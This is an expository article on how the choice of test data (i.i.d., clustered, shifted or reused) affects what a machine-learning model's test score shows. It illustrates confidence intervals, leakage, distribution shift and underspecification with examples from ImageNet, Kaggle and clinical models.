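# Choosing test data to judge a model's reliability: i.i.d., dependent, unbalanced, out-of-distribution and synthetic test sets

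## What a test score measures

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph of stained tissue, and returns a prediction, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Before relying on a model, people want to know how often it will be wrong. They usually find out by running it on examples with known answers that were not used to fit it, and counting the mistakes. The result, such as an accuracy of 94%, is a test score.

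Strictly, a test score describes only how the model performed on the test examples, but almost everyone uses it to predict performance on new data, such as next month's patients or pictures from a camera that isn't installed yet. How accurate that prediction is depends largely on where the test examples came from, which someone has to decide before testing the model.

### Loss, risk and held-out data

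Write f for the model, x for an input and y for the correct answer, or label. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how bad a prediction is. The simplest, zero-one loss, equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its average loss over an entire distribution of examples, most of which nobody will ever collect. Let Q stand for the deployment distribution, meaning the distribution of inputs and correct answers that the model meets in use. The risk in use is then

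R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

where E_Q is the average over Q. With zero-one loss the risk is simply the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

Nobody can compute R_Q(f), because nobody has the whole of Q in hand. The standard substitute, which Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) set out in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, is to average the loss over a finite sample S of n examples that the training never touched:

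R̂_S(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A test score estimates a model's performance using held-out data, which are examples the model was not trained on. Held-out data matter because a model can learn quirks of its training examples as well as the general pattern. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that medical models often look excellent on the data used to develop them and much worse on separate data, even when both come from the same population.

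Developers normally divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's internal parameters, and the validation set to decide how many layers to use, how long to train and which of, say, forty versions to keep. One of the forty is likely to suit the validation examples unusually well by chance, so the winner's validation score is too high to rely on. Developers therefore need a test set, which they should use once, on the finished model.

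The vocabulary is less tidy than the scheme. Medical statisticians say "validation" for what machine-learning researchers call testing. And for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most researchers have both developed and scored their models on the official validation set, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

### Three assumptions

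Anyone who reads R̂_S(f) as an estimate of R_Q(f) is assuming that:

1. the test examples come from the deployment distribution;
2. the test examples are independent of one another;
3. the test examples are independent of how developers trained and chose the model.

If the test examples come from a distribution other than Q, the score estimates the wrong quantity, and a larger test set only makes that estimate more precise. If the examples depend on one another, the score may still be right on average, but it is far less certain than the sample size suggests. For example, a thousand image patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so they contain far less information than a thousand independent examples.

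Dependence between the test data and the model makes the score too good. One cause is leakage, where the training and test data share information that will not be available in use, such as a second photograph of the same mole. Another is reuse, where developers repeatedly adjust the model after looking at its test score.

Machine learning practitioners commonly shuffle a single dataset and set part of it aside for testing. If the dataset's examples were drawn independently to begin with, the test and training examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution, P. Shuffling makes the test data resemble the training data, but it doesn't make either resemble Q.

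*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined how often researchers use i.i.d. test data, reviewing 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 used i.i.d. test data and 53 used test data from some other distribution (a paper could do both). A researcher comparing how much two learning algorithms learn from the same data has good reason to hold the distribution fixed, and Hutchinson and colleagues do not treat the practice as a mistake. The problem arises when someone uses the same score to decide whether to deploy a model. That decision relies on an assumption they call test data validity, which is that accuracy on the test data is a good estimate of accuracy in use.

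### Splitting the gap between score and use

To see how far that assumption can fail, and why, take the gap between the deployed error rate and the measured one, then add and subtract the model's risk on P:

R_Q(f) − R̂_S(f) = [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)] + [R_P(f) − R̂_S(f)]

The bracket R_Q(f) − R_P(f) is the effect of shift, the difference in the same model's risk between the distribution it is used on and the one behind its training data. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) attributes this difference to the change in distribution. The bracket R_P(f) − R̂_S(f) does not depend on deployment. It contains sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows, plus any bias from leakage or reuse, which may not shrink.

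Suppose a classifier errs on 4% of its test examples, some of which are near-copies of training examples. It would err on 6% of fresh data from P, and in use it errs on 15%. Leakage then accounts for 2 points of the 11-point gap and shift for the other 9, but neither can be inferred from the 4% alone. The two effects can also cancel. If the deployed inputs were easier than the training data, the error rate on a leaky test could equal the error rate in use, so a match between the two does not prove that the test was sound.

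Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. When they scored a decade's worth of models on the new sets, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy: chance in drawing the new images, over-tuning to the old images, and a real difference between the old and new distributions. Chance was too small to explain the drop, because a test set of 10,000 images gives a 95% confidence interval of at most about one point either way. Over-tuning should have hurt recent models most, since their developers had had the longest to tune to the old images. But the drop was smaller for more accurate models. Each point of accuracy gained on the old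 ImageNet set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. The remaining explanation was that the new pictures were slightly harder, even though they came from the same photo-sharing site and a similar upload period, and were labelled under the same instructions. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

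A follow-up, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), splits the ImageNet drop further by isolating the part that comes from a mismatch in selection frequency, the rate at which human labellers accepted an image as an example of its class. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applies the three-way split to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The method needs many models because, as Recht and colleagues admit, it is unclear how to tell over-tuning from distribution shift with only one.

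Without further assumptions, even a very large i.i.d. test set can't put an upper bound on the effect of shift. In Zhao's proof, some region A of possible inputs never occurs under P but does occur under Q. The proof compares two worlds whose correct answers agree everywhere outside A and are opposite inside it. Both worlds produce identical training data, so a learner that sees only data from P returns the same model in both, and that model has to be wrong on A in at least one of them.

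Zhao states the result for training, but it also applies to testing, because test data from P contain no examples from A either. With two possible answers, the model's answer to each input in A is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds. So if A makes up 20% of the inputs in use, the model is wrong on at least 10% of all inputs in one of the worlds, even if it gets a perfect i.i.d. score in both.

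### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one it is tested or used on. This definition is too broad to help testers much, so researchers classify shifts by which parts of the distribution stay the same.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the rule from input to correct answer stays the same. Mohseni and colleagues give weather and lighting as causes. Fog, for example, changes how a pedestrian looks but not the correct label. In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change, while the inputs that go with each answer look as they did before. Their example is a model that learns to spot pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in summer, when the disease is rare, and is then used in winter, when it is common. In concept shift, the rule itself changes. If pathologists redrew the line between suspicious and malignant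 cells, some images would need a different label.

Covariate shift sounds like the safest kind of distribution shift, but it can make a model fail badly. Zhao describes a toy problem with two features: a core feature that determines the correct answer everywhere, and a spurious feature that agrees with the answer at a rate that varies from place to place. If that rate is 95% in the training data and the model learns to use only the spurious feature, it will have 95% accuracy on an i.i.d. test but 10% accuracy in a place where the rate is 10%. This is formally covariate shift because the rule from the full input to the answer is the same in both places.

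Shifts can also be sorted by source. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera or a year. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real shifts, treats both training and test data as mixtures of domains. Each mixture has the distribution P = Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution of domain d and q_d is its share of the mixture. A shift between domains is a change in these shares between training and test.

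In domain generalisation, the test domains do not appear in the training data. For example, an ecologist trains an animal classifier on photographs from one set of camera traps and then uses it on new ones. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in the training data, but in different proportions. One of the WILDS tasks is to classify land use from satellite images, with every world region present in the training data. Koh and colleagues report that one model was 55.3% accurate on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, so its overall score depends heavily on the proportion of test images from each region.

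The usual summary is average error over the new domains for domain generalisation, and error on the worst domain for subpopulation shift. The satellite task is a hybrid of the two, since its test images also come from later years than its training images. These datasets don't show how often shifts reduce performance in general, because Koh and colleagues picked ones where performance dropped. They list several others where the shift made no appreciable difference.

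### Getting it right and knowing when to abstain

People use "out-of-distribution" for two separate abilities. Generalisation means answering correctly on inputs from a shifted distribution. Detection means recognising that an input is unfamiliar, so the system can abstain or pass the case to a person.

Zhao's example is a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 slides, 400 come from the new scanner, and the detector rejects them all. The classifier then errs on 18 of the 600 slides it accepts. Its error rate on accepted slides is a low 3%, but its coverage, the share of cases it answers, is only 60%. The 3% is also no evidence of how well it would do on slides from the new scanner, because it classified none of them.

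The opposite failure is a confident wrong answer. A classifier's probabilities must add up to one across the classes it was trained on, so it can assign a high probability to one of them even when an image belongs to none.

Generalisation and detection need different test data. In a test of generalisation, every input needs a correct answer that the model could in principle give. Tests of detection mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the labels only need to show which are unfamiliar. Often the model has no correct answer to choose for the unfamiliar inputs. For example, Mohseni and colleagues mention testing a model trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes with ImageNet pictures of things outside those classes. A model could do well on that test and still have poor accuracy on the ten familiar classes when the pictures come from a new camera.

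### Writing down the claim

Before choosing test data, researchers have to state what the score should show. In medicine they often don't. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) criticise the common practice of testing clinical prediction models on whatever dataset is convenient. They propose the term "targeted validation" for testing a model in the population and setting where doctors will use it. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a review of cardiovascular models in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the population of intended use. One study in the review applied a model from tertiary care (specialist referral centres) in secondary care, where patients were older, more of them had several risk factors, and the outcome was rarer. The model severely overestimated their risk.

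A usable claim states who or what will be new to the model in use, where, over what period, in what proportions, and what each kind of error costs. For a tumour classifier it might read:

> The model's average loss is below 0.15 per image patch, counting a missed tumour as 20 false alarms. This applies to lymph-node slides from patients the model has never seen, at the three hospitals that supplied its training data, during 2027, with tumour in about 5% of patches.

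"Patients the model has never seen" determines what to hold out, and the hospitals and the year determine where and when to collect the test data. People most often leave out the proportions and costs, but these can change which model looks better.

Classifier A misses 10% of tumour patches and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean ones. Classifier B misses 4% and raises a false alarm on 8%. Both have 94% accuracy on a test set that is half tumour, but if a miss counts as 20 units of loss and a false alarm as 1, the loss per thousand patches is 1,010 for A and 440 for B. When tumour makes up 5% of patches, as in the claim, A's accuracy rises to 97.6% and B's falls to 92.2%, while their losses are 119 and 116. Accuracy is therefore the same for both on the balanced set, where B is much better, and strongly favours A at 5% tumour, where their losses are almost equal.

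Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, would say that this is still not enough. Any average over a distribution is most sensitive to common cases, so a system with 99% accuracy can still fail badly on the remaining 1%. For a driving system, misreading a pedestrian is a worse mistake than misreading a can on the road. Weighting errors by severity in the loss function accounts for that difference, but only for cases in the test set. For rare and dangerous cases, Rostamzadeh and colleagues want developers to write deliberate tests, as software engineers do.

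*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives another reason why the place and period in the claim matter: patient populations and measurement procedures vary and change over time, so performance will differ between hospitals and between years. It concludes that testing has to continue after a model's release, and that one favourable result never justifies saying without qualification that a model works.

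### One tumour classifier, three test sets

Suppose a team has trained a classifier on slides from three hospitals. Each image patch comes from a slide, each slide from a patient, and each patient from a hospital. "New data" can mean new patches, new slides, new patients or new hospitals, depending on what the team wants to claim about the classifier.

| Intended use | What to hold out | What test and training data may still share |
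|---|---|---|
| New slides from known patients | Whole slides | Patients, hospitals, stains, scanners |
| New patients at the same hospitals | Every slide from the held-out patients | Hospitals, stains, scanners |
| New hospitals | Every slide from the held-out hospitals | The task and the type of tissue |

If a model will be used to follow up existing patients, the test set needs whole new slides, but these can come from patients in the training data. The model may have learned how a given patient's tissue looks, which does no harm because that knowledge will also be available in use. If the model will be used on new patients, this overlap is leakage, and the team has to split the data by patient. If it will be used at new hospitals, stains and scanners shared by the training and test sets are leakage too. *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization* (2022) lists patient populations,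 slide staining and image acquisition as differences between hospitals that can lower accuracy.

The new-hospital test will usually make the model look worse than it would be for known patients at known hospitals. A team that plans to use the model only for those patients could therefore discard one that would have served it well.

The public dataset for this task, Camelyon17-WILDS, shows how easily a test set can fail to serve any of the three uses. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that the training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals, and that the in-distribution test set has 33,560 patches from the same 30 slides. This test set is a reasonable baseline for measuring the effect of a change of hospital, but as a forecast it covers only new patches from slides already in the training set, which no clinic needs. Half the patches in every set contain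 tumour, so the accuracies also assume a proportion that a working laboratory may never see.

A fourth hospital supplies the validation data and a fifth supplies the test data for measuring performance at new hospitals. Developers can therefore compare models on an unfamiliar hospital without using the one reserved for the final score. The final test set has 85,054 patches, but they come from ten slides at one hospital, so they are a sample of only one new hospital.

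## Testing on i.i.d. data

The easiest test set to obtain is a random held-out part of the team's own data. If the examples are independent draws from P, the distribution behind the training data, the score estimates R_P(f), the model's risk on P. Basic probability theory then gives the likely size of the error.

### The binomial interval

Let p be the model's true error rate on P. Each test example is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability p, so the number of errors k among n examples follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n gives the measured error rate p̂ = k/n, which has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). For large n the distribution is close to a normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Nobody knows p, so testers substitute p̂ and report the interval

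p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

A model that makes 50 errors on 1,000 examples has a measured accuracy of 95%, and the formula gives a margin of about 1.4 points either way. On 10,000 examples the margin is about 0.4 points. Ten times the data makes the estimate only about three times as precise, because the margin shrinks with the square root of n. Varoquaux's lecture slides, *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck*, tabulate these margins for several accuracies and give −5 to +4 points for 95% accuracy on 100 examples.

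The "95%" means that if many teams each drew a fresh test set and computed the interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true error rate. The formula is unreliable when there are few errors. For five errors in 100, it gives a range of 0.7% to 9.3%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly, runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. Both methods assume independent examples, so their intervals would be far too narrow for a thousand patches from one slide.

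Testing two models on the same examples allows a more precise comparison than looking at their separate confidence intervals. Say model A gets 95.0% on 10,000 examples and model B gets 95.4%, so B is right on 40 more. Examples that both get right or both get wrong are no evidence of which is better. If the models disagree on only 100 examples, and B is right on 70 of them, the difference is 0.4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.2. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 900 examples, and the margin would be about 0.6, too wide to say which is better.

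### Hoeffding's bound

The binomial interval only works for zero-one loss. Hoeffding's bound covers any loss between 0 and 1, however the losses are distributed:

Pr(|R̂_S(f) − R_P(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 4.3 points for 1,000 examples and 1.4 points for 10,000. These margins are about three times as wide as the binomial ones at 95% accuracy, because the bound has to hold for every distribution of losses. If the loss runs from 0 to B, the margin is multiplied by B.

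That factor matters for the claim that the tumour classifier's average loss is below 0.15, with a miss counted as 20 false alarms. Classifier B, with a 4% miss rate and an 8% false-alarm rate, has a true average loss of 0.116 when 5% of patches are tumour. On 10,000 independent patches, Hoeffding's margin is 20 × 0.0136, or 0.27, which is too wide to support the claim. A normal interval based on the actual spread of the losses has a margin of 0.018, which is narrow enough to support it.

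The narrower interval is trustworthy only if the test set contains a reasonable number of misses. A test set of 10,000 patches should contain about 20, but one of 1,000 should contain only about two and has a 13.5% chance of containing none. With no misses, the measured loss would be around 0.08, all from false alarms, and the interval would also be narrow because the sample would include none of the high losses that misses cause.

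### The rule of three

When a test finds no failures, the binomial formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is absurd. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would not make this result surprising. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. For example, if a model has no failures in 3,000 trials, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

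An upper limit of 0.1% isn't very reassuring for rare, serious failures, because it still allows a thousand failures in a million uses. If one failure does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary mistakes, a 0.1% failure rate does as much harm, on average, as ten ordinary mistakes per use. To bring the limit down to one in a million, a team would need three million independent trials without a failure. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a test of 3,000 examples has a 74% chance of finding no failures.

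Only trials in which the failure could have happened count towards n. If 5% of 3,000 patches contain tumour, n is 150 for missed tumours, and a classifier that misses none of them could still have a miss rate as high as 2%. The team can lower that limit only by testing more patches that contain tumour.

### Reusing one test set

All these calculations assume that nobody used the test examples to build or choose the model. Some reuse widens the margin of error only slightly. Suppose a team fixes K models before looking at any scores. The chance that at least one score is off by ε or more is at most K times the chance for a single model, so Hoeffding's margin becomes √(ln(2K/0.05)/(2n)). With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.4 points for one model and 2.3 points for a thousand.

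But developers usually look at a score, change the model and test again, so each model depends on the scores before it. A guarantee then has to cover every model they might have built after any sequence of scores. A score on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, so there are up to 10,001⁹⁹⁹ possible versions of the thousandth model. Putting that number into the formula gives a margin of 68 points, which is too wide to be useful.

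Random guessing is enough to show how reusing a test set can inflate a score. Suppose a competitor submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, reverses every set that scored below 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote. The result will score about 79% on this test and 50% on any new one. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a related strategy, "Freedman's attack", in which a competitor uses leaderboard scores to choose a model's features.

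One defence is to release fewer scores. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt propose that a competition announce a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. They tried this on 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and the rankings hardly changed. The protection was unnecessary in that contest, since the leading submissions did slightly worse on the examples behind the public leaderboard than on the hidden ones. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* presents an attack on the Ladder that exploits the best score it reveals, and suggests publishing a randomly resampled estimate instead.

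### The rebuilt image test sets

Researchers had tuned models to ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost a decade, so both are natural places to look for damage from reusing test sets. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new ImageNet pictures and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures. They took the CIFAR-10 pictures from the larger collection that the original came from, and two graduate students on the team labelled them. For ImageNet, they paid at least ten online workers to judge each candidate picture.

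Accuracy fell on both new test sets, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and stayed first. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and dropped to third, while AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. Someone using the old test sets to choose between two models would usually have picked the better one, but would have expected it to be more accurate than it was.

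The best evidence that data collection caused the drop is a second experiment, in which Recht and colleagues assembled three ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidate pictures. The sets differed only in how often the workers had accepted a picture as an example of its class.

| How they chose the pictures | Average acceptance rate | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
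| To match the acceptance rates of the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from pictures with a rate of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most accepted pictures in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets were new, so nobody could have tuned a model to them, and reuse can't explain the 14-point spread between them. That spread is larger than the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few models built to match it.

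The drop in the first row of the table is surprising, because pictures with matching acceptance rates should have been about equally hard. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues trace much of the drop to noise in the matching. With only about ten workers per picture, a mediocre picture sometimes gets a high rate by luck. The new candidate pool probably had more mediocre pictures than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered theirs, so a new picture with the same measured rate was on average worse. They compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that land heads every time, which look two-headed but would land heads only about half the time if flipped again.

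When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. They estimate that this difference accounts for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point average drop, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained.

One argument against overfitting was that each point gained on the old ImageNet test set went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. The correction weakens this argument by lowering the slope to 1.01 ± 0.09. The gap between the two scores still doesn't grow for newer models, but it no longer clearly shrinks. Reuse of the old test set could also have inflated every model's score on it by a similar amount, without changing the ranking or the slope. Recht and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, and it could explain some of the remaining 3.6-point gap.

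### Evidence from competitions

Kaggle's competitions allow a cleaner test, because the fresh data come from the same distribution as the reused data. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors submit predictions for both but see only their public score until the competition ends. If a model does better on the public part than on the private part, the difference is due to either chance or tuning to the public scores.

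*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that used accuracy, the average difference was usually less than two points and was negative about as often as positive. There were five outliers. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. The other four had very small test sets, if we include one with about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

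There were some signs of mild overfitting. Gaps too large to be chance were more common than they should have been, especially among the top 10% of submissions. But the gaps were small. In an insurance competition with 24,532 submissions, the leading models' public scores were too high by about one point. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against this kind of overfitting.

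Results on language data are similar. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) reports no evidence, on a rebuilt test set, that models had overfit the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD after more than five years of heavy use. It suggests that this is because the models people test are very similar. If a thousand models make nearly the same mistakes, their scores rise and fall together, and luck inflates the best score much less than it would among a thousand unrelated models.

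More recently, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) analyzed 15 years of the platform's data and found that public and private scores generally move in parallel over time, though both vary considerably. This agrees with the earlier result but is weaker evidence, because two scores can rise together with a constant gap between them.

Overfitting to the test set is a greater concern when the set is small. Varoquaux describes a competition to diagnose autism from brain images in which analysts overfitted the public set, and another to outline lung tumours in which scores were worse on the private set. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automated searches over training settings, such as how fast a model learns. It cites experiments in which the chosen model often did worse on test data than on validation data, especially with about 1,000 examples or fewer, though longer searches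 did not make the problem worse.

If a team has 10,000 or more independent test examples, reusing them will probably shift measured accuracy by about a point at most, while a small change in how someone selects the pictures can shift it by more than ten. A team with a few hundred examples has good reason to leave them unused until the final evaluation.

### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same risk on P. Even a large, fresh i.i.d. test set with little sampling error can't distinguish these models, so which one a team gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training).

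Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which the disease spreads and the average time D for which people stay infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at rate β − 1/D, so early data determine that difference but not β or D separately. A fast-spreading disease with a short infectious period fits the early data as well as a slower one with a longer period, yet the two can lead to peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

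D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in large neural networks. They trained copies of a model that differed only in the random seed, checked that their i.i.d. scores matched, and then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour, such as handling blurred images.

In one case they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on clean images barely predicted its score on corrupted ones. A larger model that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its copies still varied much more on corrupted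 images than on clean ones.

Another team trained ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because only 287 photographs came from that camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the excess was unlikely to be due to chance even after allowing for the difference in size (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on all four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic choosing between these two copies would have had no reason to prefer either based on the i.i.d. test.

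These results are compatible with the stable rankings on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. The models there ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original images, and differences that large tend to carry over to new data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose i.i.d. scores were almost identical, so those scores were of little use for predicting which models would do better on new data.

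### Why the test misses spurious features

Suppose a skin-cancer classifier can use either the shape of a lesion or the presence of a ruler, which doctors tend to place beside suspicious lesions, and each feature alone gives the right answer for 95% of the training distribution. A model that uses only shape and one that uses only the ruler will both score about 95% on an i.i.d. test. Because the data is split randomly, rulers appear next to cancers just as often in the test data as in the training data, so using the ruler improves accuracy on both.

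In principle, the test set contains evidence against the ruler model. In about 50 of the 1,000 test images, a ruler suggests the wrong diagnosis, and the model gets all of them wrong. But these errors look like an ordinary 5% error rate unless someone has recorded which images contain rulers and scores the mismatched ones separately. If the ruler matched the diagnosis in every image, even separate scoring wouldn't help, because no test image could distinguish the two models.

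D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can come to rely on a spurious feature. In the first, the feature improves accuracy on P beyond what the legitimate features allow. They cite a skin-lesion model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks carried information that may not have been in the rest of the image, so a model would have to use them to get the best possible i.i.d. score, and every well-trained copy should share the fault. In the second, the pipeline is underspecified. A model without the fault scores just as well, and some training runs may produce it.

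The second situation is more hopeful, but stress-testing one copy doesn't show how another will perform. If a team retrains its classifier with a new seed and gets the same i.i.d. score, it still has to repeat the stress tests. It also can't find the most robust copy by choosing the one with the best i.i.d. score. When D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a genetic risk score from interchangeable genetic markers, the rank correlation between performance on British test data and performance on people from other backgrounds was only 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement.

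### What the i.i.d. test is good for

An i.i.d. test is still the most direct way to detect overfitting to the training data. If a classifier is right on 99.8% of its training patches and 91% of held-out patches from the same distribution, the gap can't come from a change of hospital or camera, so the team can look for a cause in the training, such as a model that is too flexible for the amount of data.

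An i.i.d. test set also suits comparisons between training runs, because both models are tested on the same examples and the distribution stays fixed. Varoquaux distinguishes between testing a finished model and testing a training method. The binomial interval covers only the random choice of test examples. To claim that one method beats another, a team should also repeat the training with different seeds and random splits, since a lucky seed won't help with new training data.

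The i.i.d. score is also the baseline for every test on shifted data. Suppose the tumour classifier is 81% accurate at a new hospital. If it is 93% accurate on new patients at the old hospitals, the change of hospital probably lowered accuracy by about 12 points, and the team should check for differences in stains and scanners. If it is only 82% accurate on those patients, the change of hospital explains little of the error, and the team needs a better classifier.

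## Testing on dependent data: people, places and time

The examples in most datasets are not independent. A hospital collects twenty records from one patient, foresters measure neighbouring plots, and a shop's sales on Tuesday resemble its sales on Monday. A cluster is a set of examples that resemble one another because they share a source. Clusters cause two problems for a tester.

A cluster with examples in both the training and test data can cause leakage, which biases the score. Having many test examples from the same cluster also makes the usual confidence interval too narrow, because those examples partly repeat one another.

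Holding out all of a patient's records solves only the first problem, because twenty held-out records still come from one person.

### Splitting by record or by person

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (2017), Saeb, Lonini and colleagues compared two ways of splitting medical data for cross-validation. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts called folds, train a model on all but one fold, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until every fold has served as test data. A record-wise split assigns records to folds at random, so most people have records in both the training and test data. A subject-wise split puts all of a person's records in the same fold.

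They illustrate the difference with four imaginary people and a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, so a subject-wise test gives about 50% accuracy. But if each person contributes ten records, a record-wise test gives 100%, because a model that has seen nine records at 0.4 from a healthy person can recognise the tenth.

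Saeb and colleagues used smartphone motion data from 30 people who each sat, stood, lay down, walked, and climbed up and down stairs. The dataset has 10,299 records of 2.56 seconds each. With data from only two people, the subject-wise error rate was 27%. It fell to 9% with 30 people and two folds, and to about 7% with 30 folds. The record-wise error rate was about 2% with either number of people. Everyone performed all six activities, so recognising a person would not have revealed the activity. The record-wise error was presumably lower because the model had already seen how each person moves. In diagnosis, the gap between the two error rates can be larger, because all of a person's records often have the same label.

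The two methods disagree, so Saeb and colleagues used a simulation to find out which is closer to the truth. They simulated records for between 4 and 32 people, half of them ill. Each measurement combined an effect of the disease, a random effect specific to the person and random variation between that person's records. They then tested the trained models on ten new simulated people. The subject-wise estimates were close to the error on these new people, while the record-wise estimates were far too low. This underestimation shrank as the number of people grew, since it is harder to identify one person among 32 than one among four.

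They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 used record-wise splits. Among the 47 papers with usable accuracy figures, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise papers and 13.0% for subject-wise ones. The papers covered different problems, so this difference doesn't isolate the bias, but it is in the direction expected from the experiments.

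### The case against subject-wise splits

Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, disagree among themselves about how far to trust subject-wise splits. Little's objection assumes a simple model in which each record comes from picking one of the study's subjects at random and then drawing from that subject's own distribution. Under this model, one subject's records resemble each other, but every draw is independent of the others. A random split therefore gives i.i.d. training and test sets, whereas a subject-wise split puts different people, and so different distributions, in the two sets.

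Little supports this with Parkinson's disease data in which each subject's distribution of a feature differed from that of the rest, while successive records from the same subject were almost uncorrelated. He adds that removing a person from the training data may remove part of the pattern the model needs, so the subject-wise error could be too high.

The mathematics is right, but Little's model treats P as a mixture of the particular people in the study, so a record-wise test estimates performance on new records from those same people. A diagnostic tool will be used on other people, each a fresh draw from the population, so the mismatch that Little counts as a flaw will occur with every new patient. The low correlation between successive records doesn't support his argument either, because it measures whether records vary together around a person's average, and the average alone is enough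 to identify the person.

He is partly right about missing training data, and the motion data suggest how large the effect is. With 30 people, the subject-wise error was 9% when the model trained on half of them and about 7% when it trained on 29, so training on fewer people added about two percentage points. But even the model trained on 29 people, which lacked only the person it was tested on, had an error rate five points above the record-wise estimate.

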